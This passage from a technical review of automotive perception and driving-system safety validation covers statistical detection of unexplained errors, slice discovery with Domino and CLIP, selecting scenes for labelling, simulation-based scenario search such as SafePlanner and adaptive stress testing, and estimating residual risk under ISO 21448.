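| Vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) affects missed detections | +29.0% | Rejected |
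| Type of road affects missed detections | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density was the only condition the experts added permanently. The fall of almost 50% comes from a separate test of how well the diagram explains occlusion, which the diagram had included from the start. The fall means that traffic density helps predict how often cars hide one another, not that the detector makes half as many unexplained errors. The result for road type was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from urban roads.

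### What a low p-value means

A low p-value means that a result was rare in the training data, given the conditions in the diagram. It is not the probability that an unknown condition is present. It also does not measure danger, since a missed car 130 metres away counts as much as one 20 metres ahead. Even a correct detection can have a low p-value if the detector misses 97% of cars in that condition.

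A scene can also be flagged by chance. Even if the diagram described the data perfectly, 5% of the records would count on average, so a scene only slightly worse than average exceeds the limit. In a scene with ten cars, one missed car in full view is enough. This may explain some of the 29 scenes in which the experts found nothing, although the Bosch team points out that such scenes could still contain a condition the experts did not recognise.

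A scene with a high p-value can still be unsafe. In the invented example, the detector misses 40% of largely hidden cars, so one such miss among 20 cars is not enough to flag the scene. The miss may be hazardous, but the diagram already accounts for it. An unlisted condition can also go unnoticed if it was common in the training data, because the learned probabilities then include the misses it causes. The method works best if the training data contain none of the rare scenes and the test data contain some, which is unlikely when the same recordings are split at random.

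The repeated test is not fully independent evidence, because the experts suggested traffic density after looking at scenes from the same recordings that the team then used to confirm it. Still, the rejection of vehicle activity shows that adding a plausible variable does not automatically improve the result. But about three quarters of the scenes flagged for missed detections remained, so traffic density explains only part of the problem.

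### Automatic discovery of weak groups

The Bosch method flags individual scenes, and experts have to work out what the scenes have in common. *Slice discovery* automates this step. A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a characteristic, such as pedestrians in dark clothing. A weak slice is one on which the network performs considerably worse than on the other inputs.

Grouping all the errors together would give a slice on which the model performs very poorly, but would not explain why. A useful slice must also be *coherent*, meaning that a person can recognise what its members share. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) proposed an influential three-step method for finding such slices in *Domino*.

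First, a separate model turns every picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. They used models such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space, so that a picture of a snowy road lies near the words "snowy road". Second, the method divides the pictures into groups by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

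where i runs over the pictures and j over the groups, z is the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the network's answer. A group scores well if its pictures are similar and the network makes the same kind of error on them. A larger γ puts more weight on the errors and less on the similarity. Third, the method averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the most common class. If the group consists of cars in snow, this removes most of what is typical of cars. The method then searches a long list of phrases for the one closest to what is left.

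Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they created from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weakness. Domino identified 36% of the weak slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name for the slice first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%. The researchers warned that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security because it leaves other weaknesses undiscovered.

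Clusters can also be too broad to be useful. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested Domino on a network meant to recognise people in portraits. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the people the network missed, and these misses are unlikely to share a single cause. Domino's descriptions were also too general for a developer to know which pictures to collect.

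Newer models write better descriptions, but the clusters can still overlap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) grouped pictures by their embeddings and asked a language model to describe in five words what ten pictures from each group had in common. With pictures of dogs, the method could identify artificially added disturbances. With military vehicles, it grouped the pictures by their surroundings, but several groups received similar descriptions. The paper concluded that the method could help testers work faster but was not ready to replace them. Many of the military pictures came from video, with little variety in their backgrounds. Recordings from cars may cause the same difficulty, because an hour on one motorway produces thousands of similar pictures.

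Another option is to group errors by concept instead of overall similarity. *CB-SLICE* (2026) does this for networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to reach an answer. It groups images for which the network got the same concepts wrong, so each group comes with an explanation. Most driving perception networks are not built this way, so the method does not work on them.

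### Searching along listed dimensions

Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid vague clusters by listing the dimensions in advance, in line with the operational design domain, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP then labels each pedestrian on most of these dimensions, and a search program looks for single attributes or pairs with a high error rate.

CLIP makes mistakes too, and these can hide a weakness. If e₁ is the error rate among the people with a given label, e₀ the rate among the others, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of the two groups that CLIP has labelled correctly, the corrected error rate is

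e = (e₁p₀ − e₀(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

In pictures taken from trains, CLIP was correct for 65% of the people it labelled as construction workers and 97% of those it did not. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. The formula then gives a miss rate of 41% for actual construction workers. The uncorrected 30% is lower because about a third of the people labelled as workers were not workers, and the detector misses such people less often. The formula assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on whether CLIP has labelled a person correctly. This assumption can fail, for instance if both CLIP and the detector have trouble with blurred pictures.

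The portraits came with reliable labels, so the correction could be checked against them. The network often failed to recognise people wearing hats. For women wearing hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. In a large collection of street scenes, the method found a group containing 14% of the pedestrians. The detector missed about 22% of this group, compared with about 6% of pedestrians overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of groups with high error rates. The pedestrian results exclude those who appeared smallest in the pictures, because CLIP could not label them reliably.

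These groups are much easier to act on than Domino's, but the method cannot find a weakness along a dimension that nobody has listed. If "construction worker" is missing from the list, the search may report bright clothing instead, or nothing. It can still find unknown combinations and unexpectedly weak groups. Free clustering is more likely to find an unlisted condition, but it may not produce a usable description of it.

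In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two. A language model suggests conditions in which a detector might fail, and automatic descriptions of the pictures provide more suggestions. A second model scores how well each object fits each suggestion. The method keeps a suggestion only if the detector's error rate rises with the score. For example, it kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate did not rise consistently with the score.

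To test this, three experts defined 21 weak slices from the errors of object detectors, and annotators marked the objects that belonged to each. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The method covered 90% of the experts' list with 102 slices, while the earlier method covered 71% with 3,666.

This is good progress, but the test provides little evidence about unknown conditions. The researchers replaced every detector output outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, which left no other errors to discover. The share of correct objects was 62% when suggestions came only from the language model's general knowledge, and 21% when they came only from the pictures. Most of the performance therefore came from conditions that a well-informed analyst might have named. In this respect the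 method resembles an automated guide-word analysis, but it also checks each suggestion against the detector's actual errors.

### Errors the network is confident about

All these methods need labels to establish that an error has occurred, and developers can label only a small part of what their cars record. They often label the images for which the network's predictions are least certain. This finds many errors near the limits of what the network has learned, but it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. Machine-learning researchers often call these *unknown unknowns*.

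A network can make confident errors when it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the object. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite networks for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These networks often missed patients who had no drain yet and most urgently needed a diagnosis. Such a network may be confident when it misses a patient because the feature it relies on is clearly absent. A lidar detector that has learned to associate cars with road level could also confidently miss the cars on a transporter. A missed object may not have a confidence score, because many detectors report scores only for the objects they find.

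Suppose a developer has a million unlabelled pictures and can label only about 2,000. The network's outputs are low-confidence for 10,000 of the pictures, and 30% of these outputs are wrong. Its outputs for the other 990,000 are high-confidence, and 0.1% of them, or 990, are wrong. Labelling 2,000 low-confidence pictures would reveal about 600 errors but none of the 990, while labelling 2,000 high-confidence ones at random would reveal about two.

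The developer can do better than random sampling if confident errors occur in similar pictures. Suppose an embedding divides the 990,000 pictures into 990 groups of 1,000, and all the confident errors lie in ten of these groups, 99 in each. Labelling one picture per group finds about one error on average, the same as random sampling, but the developer can then label the rest of that error's group and find the other 98. There is about a one-in-three chance that the first round finds no error to follow up. Grouping also does not help with scattered errors, such as those caused by particular patterns of leaves.

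Developers can also pay people to find images that the network gets wrong, and pay them more when the network is confident in its mistake. People can bring in images from outside the recordings, which no selection method can do. However, they tend to look for things that seem strange to a human, and these may not be what causes a lidar detector to make mistakes.

### Selecting recordings for labelling

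A fleet of test cars records far more data than people can review, so developers use automatic signals to choose scenes for labelling. Each signal misses a different kind of error.

| Reason for selecting a scene | Example | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A sign scores just above the threshold | Errors the network is confident about |
| A gap in a track | A cyclist disappears for ten frames and returns | Objects the network never detects |
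| Disagreement between sensors | The lidar measures an obstacle where the camera network reports none | Objects that both miss |
| Distance from the training data | A picture's embedding is far from all the others | New conditions that hardly change the embedding |
| Match with a description | "Bicycle partly hidden by a person" | Conditions nobody has described |

Software that works on recordings can use later frames, unlike a monitor that has to recognise unfamiliar inputs while driving. A distant grey shape may be impossible to identify at first but obvious three seconds later, when the car is close. The software can then carry the label back to the earlier frames and check whether the detector should have reported the object sooner. This also shows where the detector missed an object in several consecutive frames.

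Once developers have described a weak slice, they can search for more examples of it. Zhang and colleagues searched a detector's training pictures for bicycles partly hidden by a person and gave those pictures more weight in further training. The detector's mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Further training on all the bicycle pictures, without this weighting, raised it only to 28.6.

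Selecting which scenes to label distorts how often errors appear to occur, as a deliberately diverse set of test scenarios does. Suppose a developer labels half of the unusual scenes and finds 40 errors, then labels one in a thousand of the ordinary scenes and finds three. The unusual scenes then contain about 80 errors and the ordinary ones about 3,000. The second estimate is very uncertain because it comes from three cases, but judging by the raw counts, almost all errors would seem to occur in unusual scenes. To estimate exposure from the data, developers therefore need to record how likely each scene was to be selected and label enough ordinary scenes at random.

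Object labels are also not enough to test a suspected condition. The Bosch team had no labels for cars on trailers, roadworks or lanes at a different height, so it could not add them to the diagram. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) suggests automating part of the labelling and ranking the conditions so that people label the most important ones first. Newer models that connect pictures and text should greatly reduce the labelling work, although developers still need to check a sample by hand and correct for the models' mistakes.

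### Correlation and missing conditions

A feature that often accompanies errors does not necessarily cause them. In the street scenes, a detector may miss people in dark clothing because of the clothing, or because people wear more dark clothes in winter, when there is less light. If low light is the cause, adding pictures of dark clothes in daylight will not solve the problem. The Bosch team acknowledges that the apparent effect of traffic density on missed detections could similarly be due to a third variable missing from the diagram.

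If developers know the third variable and have labels for it, they can adjust for it. Adee did this for occlusion, after finding that dense traffic affects both occlusion and missed detections. The adjusted probability of a miss is

P(miss | do(occlusion)) = Σₜ P(miss | occlusion, t) · P(t),

where t is the traffic density and "do" means setting the level of occlusion instead of merely observing it. The ordinary probability of a miss uses the traffic densities at which cars were actually hidden, while the adjusted one uses those of the traffic as a whole. For largely hidden cars in one area, 40 to 60 metres away lengthwise and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the adjustment raised the probability of a miss from 0.79 to 0.95. Adee points out that a developer with a limit of 0.8 would have accepted the first figure and rejected the second.

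The ordinary probability is the right one for predicting how often the detector will miss hidden cars in the same mix of traffic, if there are enough data. The adjusted probability is better for judging the effect of occlusion itself, or for predicting how the detector will perform in a region where hidden cars occur at different traffic densities. Both may be unreliable for areas with few records, and some areas in Adee's maps had none.

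A more direct test of a cause is to change one feature and keep everything else the same, for instance by having the same person walk the same route in different clothes. If the detector's result changes consistently, the clothes affect detection. Developers can do this on a test track or in simulation, but ordinary recordings rarely contain pairs of scenes that differ in only one feature.

Recordings also cannot reveal errors in conditions the cars never encountered while recording. If no overturned lorry appears in the data, there is no error to flag, group to describe or unusual picture to select. A language model may still suggest the condition, but the data cannot confirm it. Conditions that do occur may still be too rare to test. Zhang and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about cars severely hidden by trees because their data contained too few such cars.

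## Searching for hazardous scenarios in simulation

In a simulator, developers can create conditions that their test cars never recorded. They can put an overturned lorry on the road or make a pedestrian start crossing half a second later, and see how the driving software reacts. But there are too many possible scenarios to simulate them all, so developers treat the task as a search problem. They try to use as few simulations as possible to find the scenarios in which the car behaves hazardously.

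### Parameters and a score

A guided search needs a scenario with adjustable parameters, a simulator, the driving system under test, and a score for how close each run came to a hazard. A common score is the smallest *time to collision* during the run, where time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they approach each other. The search program looks for parameter values that bring this score closer to zero.

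Suppose the car under test drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 17 m/s. The system takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² until the speeds match. The gap shrinks by 8 metres in the first second and by another 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres during the braking, so the cars collide if the initial gap is less than 16 metres.

| Gap at the cut-in | Smallest time to collision |
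|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.8 s |
| 20 m | 1.4 s |
| 17 m | 0.7 s |
| 15 m | 0 (collision) |

The score falls steadily as the gap shrinks, so a program that searches for lower scores will try smaller gaps. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first three gaps and would not show where to search next.

A real driving system has no such formula, and finding each value requires a simulation. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the car's path with five parameters. It allows seven speeds for the car, five for the pedestrian or cyclist, eight angles of approach, nine starting distances and six starting times, which makes 15,120 combinations. A 30-second scenario takes 20 to 25 seconds to simulate, so one computer could run them all in about four days. If the developer added 20 conditions that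 may each be present or absent, running every combination would take more than 11,000 years.

Triggering conditions also have to be expressed as parameters before they can be simulated. The tool described in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* turns "heavy snow at night" into visibility of at most 500 metres, 20% less grip and less than 1 lux of light. Heavy snow alone would allow up to 2,000 lux, but where two conditions limit the same parameter, the tool applies the stricter limit. This method can miss effects that arise only when conditions combine. For example, snowflakes at night reflect the car's headlights into its camera, and a simulation will show this only if somebody has modelled it.

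### Covering pairs of conditions

Some methods use no score. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls them naive search, as opposed to guided search by optimisation or learning. Naive search includes random sampling and *combinatorial testing*, which aims to cover every combination of a few conditions at a time without testing every combination of all of them.

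The usual tool is a *covering array*, a short list of tests in which all combinations of values for any t parameters occur at least once. For example, 20 conditions that may each be present or absent have over a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests cover every pair of values (t = 2). *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures.

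Covering single values is a much weaker goal than covering pairs of values. Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100% coverage of their parameter space after 1,024 runs, but their measure requires only that each value occur in some run. Nine runs could achieve that coverage, because no parameter has more than nine values. Covering all pairs would take at least 72 runs, one for each pairing of an angle with a distance.

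Some combinations are impossible, such as a left turn on a road without a junction. *ComOpT* (2021) presents a tool that excludes these and uses integer programming (optimisation with whole numbers) to choose the next scenario so that it adds as many new combinations as possible. Finding the shortest list of scenarios is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in all large cases, so developers usually settle for a reasonably short one. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the tool found many failures in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

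A list of pairs can miss a failure that requires three conditions. The 90% figure may also be too optimistic for neural networks, because a network combines thousands of pixel values at once, while a decision in ordinary software usually depends on a few variables. The 25 pedestrian scenarios chosen for the SMIRK emergency brake covered every pair of values but did not reveal its problem with the construction worker.

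Covering arrays also require a list of discrete values for each parameter. If "short gap" includes both 15 and 17 metres, a test at 17 metres covers it without revealing the collision at 15. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) therefore uses a covering array for the discrete parameters and a guided search for the continuous ones.

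### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search starts with a set of scenarios and changes them at random. It simulates the new versions, keeps those with the best scores and repeats the process. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this method on the planner of Apollo 7.0.

They describe this planner as using decision rules and optimisation programs, with no learned component. It sorts the traffic situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights, and then calculates a path. The researchers could therefore find the possible transitions between types by reading the code. They found 80 and could test 30. Combining these with up to 32 behaviours of one other vehicle gave them 712 starting scenarios. The search then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed.

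The score was a weighted sum of three averages over the run: the distance to the other vehicle, the distance from the centre of the lane, and the angle between the car and the lane. Averages can hide a brief danger. A car that stays 30 metres away for 29 seconds and comes within 1 metre in the last second has an average distance of 29 metres.

In 20,635 tests, the search found 520 hazardous behaviours. The researchers sorted these into 156 groups, then analysed the causes and reduced the groups to 15. At most 113 of the 520 behaviours were collisions. In the others, the car stood still for too long or failed to complete its mission, which included 54 failures to make an emergency stop. A car that stops permanently at a junction can still cause an accident.

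Some of the causes were small. Apollo does not change lanes if the centres of the two lanes are too far apart. The limit on the test map was 3.8 metres, but the measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the car could not reach its destination, and it did not alert the driver. In another case, Apollo placed a virtual wall at a stop line to make the car wait, which it can remove only while it classifies the situation as a stop sign. If Apollo recalculated the route just after the front of the car had crossed the line, the classification changed, the wall stayed in place and the car remained stopped. Kim and colleagues present SafePlanner as a tool for finding functional insufficiencies, although the second case looks more like an ordinary programming mistake. They corrected four of the 15 causes, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

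In nine-hour runs, purely random testing found four distinct causes and the full SafePlanner method found ten. Removing either the systematic starting scenarios or the evolutionary search reduced the ten to seven. Guidance clearly helped, but random testing did better than one might expect.

SafePlanner's use of branch coverage does not carry over to learned planners. Its tests reached 63% of the decision branches in the parts of the planner under study, so the researchers could see which branches remained untested. A neural network usually performs the same calculations for every input, so one test would give complete code coverage without showing how the network behaves on other inputs. Developers can still use the evolutionary search, because it needs only a score from each run.

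### Scenarios from crashes and surrogate models

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, also tested Apollo 7.0 but took the scenario from real accidents. The source was a Chinese database with 143 suitable crashes between two passenger cars, most commonly rear-end collisions. The scenario's four parameters are the speeds of both cars, the distance between them and the braking of the car in front. Dividing each parameter's range into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios.

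The search uses *simulated annealing*. It changes one parameter at a time and accepts the new scenario if its minimum time to collision is lower than the current scenario's. If the minimum is higher by Δ, the search still accepts the scenario with probability exp(−Δ/T). T starts high and gradually falls, so the search accepts less hazardous scenarios often at first and less often later. This helps it leave a group of similar crashes and find others.

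In 11,000 tests, 23.0% of the scenarios that the annealing search chose ended in a crash, compared with 13.5% for an evolutionary search and 4.4% for random testing. Zhou also reports that the annealing search covered 96.8% of the crash scenarios, but this counts only crashes that at least one of the compared methods found. Random testing tried at most 18% of the grid, so it should have found about 18% of the crashes, yet by the same measure it covered 25%. This suggests that the methods together missed more than a quarter of the crashes, and that the annealing search found at most about 70%.

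The scenario also takes place in clear daylight on a dry, straight road, because these conditions were common in the crash data. The search can therefore find dangerous combinations of speed and distance, but it cannot show whether a bend, low sun or a wet lens triggers a perception error.

When simulations are slow, developers can fit a *surrogate model*, a simple function that predicts the score from the parameters. They search the surrogate, which takes almost no time, then simulate the most promising scenarios and refit the function with the new results. In the cut-in example, a straight line through the scores at 30 and 20 metres reaches zero at about 9 metres. A simulation at 9 metres ends in a collision, and a few more runs between 9 and 20 metres show that the boundary between collision and no collision is near 16 metres.

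This works because the score changes smoothly. Suppose a neural network also misses the other car at gaps between 24 and 25 metres because of a bridge behind it. The line predicts a safe result there, so the search is unlikely to test those gaps. Zhou notes that such methods depend heavily on the accuracy of the surrogate, and this is hardest to achieve for the sudden, narrow failures typical of learned components.

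### Adaptive stress testing

The methods described so far mostly choose the scenario before the run starts. *Adaptive stress testing* instead chooses disturbances during the run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

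At each time step, a learning program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how much error to add to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It learns by trial and error from a reward, with the aim of causing a collision through the least unusual disturbances. Each step before the end of the run earns

−log(1 + M),

where M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected one, in units that work like standard deviations. An expected disturbance costs nothing, while one with M = 2 costs log 3, or about 1.1. If the run ends without a collision, the program loses another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It therefore learns first to bring them together and then to do so with as few improbable movements as possible.

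Koren and colleagues compared *tree search*, which explores branching sequences of disturbances, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Tree search needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion simulation steps. The network needed 0.8 to 1 million and found collisions that were more likely to occur. At 100 steps per run, 800,000 steps are 8,000 runs, which are quick in their very simple simulator but would take about two days at the speed of Chandra Shekar and Arab's simulations. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that the original method also had to start again for every initial position of the pedestrian, even though similar positions lead to similar failures. Their revised version solved problems that would have been intractable for the original.

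"Most likely" here depends on a model in which pedestrians, on average, keep the same course and speed whatever the car does. The method can rank failures by how unusual they are under this model, but real pedestrians often look and stop, so the ranking cannot be used to estimate how often the failures occur on a street.

Lee also describes a version that searches for scenarios in which one system fails but another succeeds. It could be particularly useful after retraining, when developers want to find scenarios that the old network handled and the new one does not.

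### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The car in the pedestrian study follows simple rules and ignores anyone who is not yet on the road. This caused the collision in one of the three set-ups, and Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should also track people beyond the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame, and the result does not show the designer what to improve.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this by changing the reward. In one experiment, a collision counted only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe distances and proper reactions. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a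 quarter of the time steps.

As Corso and colleagues explain, these rules classify an action as improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that drives too fast past a row of parked vehicles, and then brakes as hard as it can when a child steps out, may therefore count as blameless. Under an analysis like that of Nolte and colleagues, the hazardous behaviour started earlier, when the car failed to slow down. A more general test of avoidability is to change the car's behaviour and see whether any reasonable alternative prevents the collision. Zhou describes a method by Calò and colleagues that searches first for collisions and then for ways to avoid them.

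Searches also tend to find the same failure repeatedly. In another experiment by Corso and colleagues, with two cars and two pedestrians, the original method found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for paths that differed from those already found. In four of the next 25 failures, the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car came too close to the first. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

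The number of hazardous cases found for each cause is also a poor guide to the cause's importance. Only two of the 520 cases SafePlanner found were collisions with a stationary vehicle. The car detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 metres and needed about 6.5 metres to stop, but the program that optimises its path for comfort prevented full braking. This fault is probably more urgent than the one behind the 65 cases in which the car repeatedly changed where it planned to pull over.

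### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can turn descriptions of hazards into simulations. Chandra Shekar and Arab used one to write simulator code for 200 scenarios. About 94% of the programs ran without syntax errors and about 92% matched their descriptions. If a developer doesn't notice a mismatch, they may record a scenario as tested when the simulator ran a different one.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) also feeds the results back to the language models. One model writes scenarios, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. Ordinary software checks the format and runs each scenario in a simulator. If a scenario causes enough failures, the first model writes similar ones. Otherwise, it must write one that differs from its recent attempts. The whole system runs on one laptop.

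The system under test is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses the movements of a simulated robot. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles, and it senses its surroundings with seven lidar beams. Because the network's choices are partly random, the researchers ran each of 512 scenarios 50 times.

They also define a formal test for a triggering condition. Let g(t) be a safety margin at time t, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. For a scenario θ,

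TC(θ) = 1 if g(t) < 0 at any time during the run, and TC(θ) = 0 otherwise.

A scenario with a value of 1 moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and one with a value of 0 counts as area 1 (known and not hazardous). This is easy to automate, but it identifies the whole scenario, whereas ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition within a scenario. To find that condition, a developer has to remove parts of the scenario and test again. A value of 0 is weak evidence that a scenario is not hazardous if the robot's behaviour varies between runs. A robot that fails in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without failing.

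The language models' scenarios caused more collisions and fewer successful runs than random ones. Hodge and colleagues identified dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point as one triggering condition. In one such scenario, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs. However, the models' scenarios usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the largest numbers allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The random scenarios had 1 to 20 tiles and either 1 to 10 or 5 to 10 obstacles. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of obstacles and tiles rather than their arrangement. A comparison with random scenarios that also had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would test this.

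The generated descriptions also need checking, because they state what a scenario was designed to do, which is not necessarily what made the robot fail. The first model revised the cluster scenario and described the new version as having fewer obstacles near the start, which was supposed to make it more reliable. Collisions fell to 89, but runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15.

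### Simulators that generate sensor data

To search for triggering conditions of a camera network, developers need realistic pictures as well as realistic movements. Conventional simulators draw the pictures with computer-game graphics software. A *learned simulator* instead uses neural networks trained on recorded drives. It may reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and show it from a new position or with an added vehicle, or it may generate a whole video from a description of the road and the traffic.

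Images from a learned simulator can look much more like camera recordings, but the simulator, like the system under test, may be unreliable on objects missing from its training data. If those data contain no overturned lorries, it may generate one that looks unlike any real lorry. A detector might then fail on the image but recognise a real overturned lorry, or the reverse. The risk is greatest if developers train both networks on the same recordings, because the same cases will be missing from both.

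A realistic appearance is therefore not enough. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring simulation quality by how well synthetic and real tests lead to the same conclusions about risk. A simulator used to find triggering conditions must also give the same results as real tests on individual scenes. Suppose a detector fails on 50 of 1,000 recorded scenes and on 50 of their generated copies, but it fails on both versions of only three scenes. The failure rates match, but chance alone would produce about the same overlap, so a failure in the simulator barely helps predict whether the detector will fail on the real scene.

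### From the simulator to the test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. The researchers first built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers simulated many combinations of the starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They then grouped the results and chose representative cases for the track.

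Of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations, five (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe on the track. Because the 62.5% comes from only eight runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 90%. The car and the pedestrian followed similar paths in simulation and on the track, but the smallest distance between them differed.

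This is encouraging evidence that searches in simulation can find real problems, but the conditions were favourable. The streets were mostly flat, with fresh markings and low speeds, and the simulator reproduced them from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. The pedestrian walked in a straight line because the equipment had to reproduce the movement. The results provide little evidence about snow, glare or unusual clothing, which are harder to simulate than a pedestrian's position.

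A simulation that wrongly shows a scenario to be unsafe wastes time, but one that wrongly shows it to be safe is more dangerous, because developers rarely have a reason to repeat apparently safe scenarios in the real world. A track programme should therefore include some of these scenarios, as this one did. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that test results count as safety evidence only if the developer has validated the tools and models behind them.

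Some errors in simulation results can be spotted without track testing. Chandra Shekar and Arab summarise one scenario in which a car hit a pedestrian although the smallest recorded distance between them was 30 metres. These results cannot both be true of the same run, so a developer would have to check how the software records collisions and distances before drawing any conclusion about the car.

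### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

In Zhou's tests, the same driving software crashed in 23.0%, 13.5% or 4.4% of scenarios, depending only on how a program chose them from the same grid. None of these figures is the car's crash rate in traffic, because even random testing gave every grid point the same weight, although some combinations of speed and distance are much more common than others.

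Zhao and colleagues define the quantity that a developer would need as the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario,

pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx.

I(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how likely x is in actual operation. This formula is essentially the earlier one for residual risk without the severity. A search finds scenarios in which the system fails but provides no information about how likely they are in operation.

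A long list of failures can therefore represent a small risk, as in the earlier example of unnecessary braking. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Such rare failures still matter for cars because manufacturers sell so many cars. In a fleet of 100,000 cars in constant operation, each 5,000-year bug would cause 20 failures a year. A five-year bug would cause 20,000, but ordinary test driving would probably reveal it first. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues find that neither targeted scenarios nor ordinary driving always improves safety more.

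A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The car may be safe, the score guiding the search may have led it away from failures, or the failures may lie outside the parameter ranges searched. High coverage does not show which explanation is correct, because it does not measure risk.

Developers can obtain a rate from selected scenarios if they know how likely each one is in traffic and correct for how they selected it, for example by importance sampling. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose taking exposure from data that vehicles upload continuously, and estimating the probability and consequences of a crash in simulation. They combine these three quantities into a total like the earlier one for residual risk. This total still omits any condition missing from the simulator.

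## Estimating the risk left by unknown scenarios

Driving on real roads can expose a car to conditions that analysts have not listed and simulators do not contain. Clause 11 of ISO 21448, which covers the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, therefore recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods. If the test drives are representative, unknown conditions occur in them as often as they will for customers, and the total number of hazardous events includes the events these conditions cause, even if nobody identifies the conditions.

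### From acceptance criterion to test distance

An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable level of risk, for example one accident per X kilometres. A *validation target* is a value that developers can test the system against to argue that it meets the criterion. ISO gives the example of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours.

Developers can justify a criterion with several arguments, all of which need a benchmark: that the system prevents more harm than it causes (a *positive risk balance*), that it is at least as safe as a comparable existing system, that it adds little to the lowest natural death rate, or that reducing the risk further would be impracticable.

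Annex C of the standard works through an example for automatic emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct step by step. The hazardous behaviour is unnecessary braking, which can cause the car behind to collide. The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions in ordinary traffic,

B = M / N,

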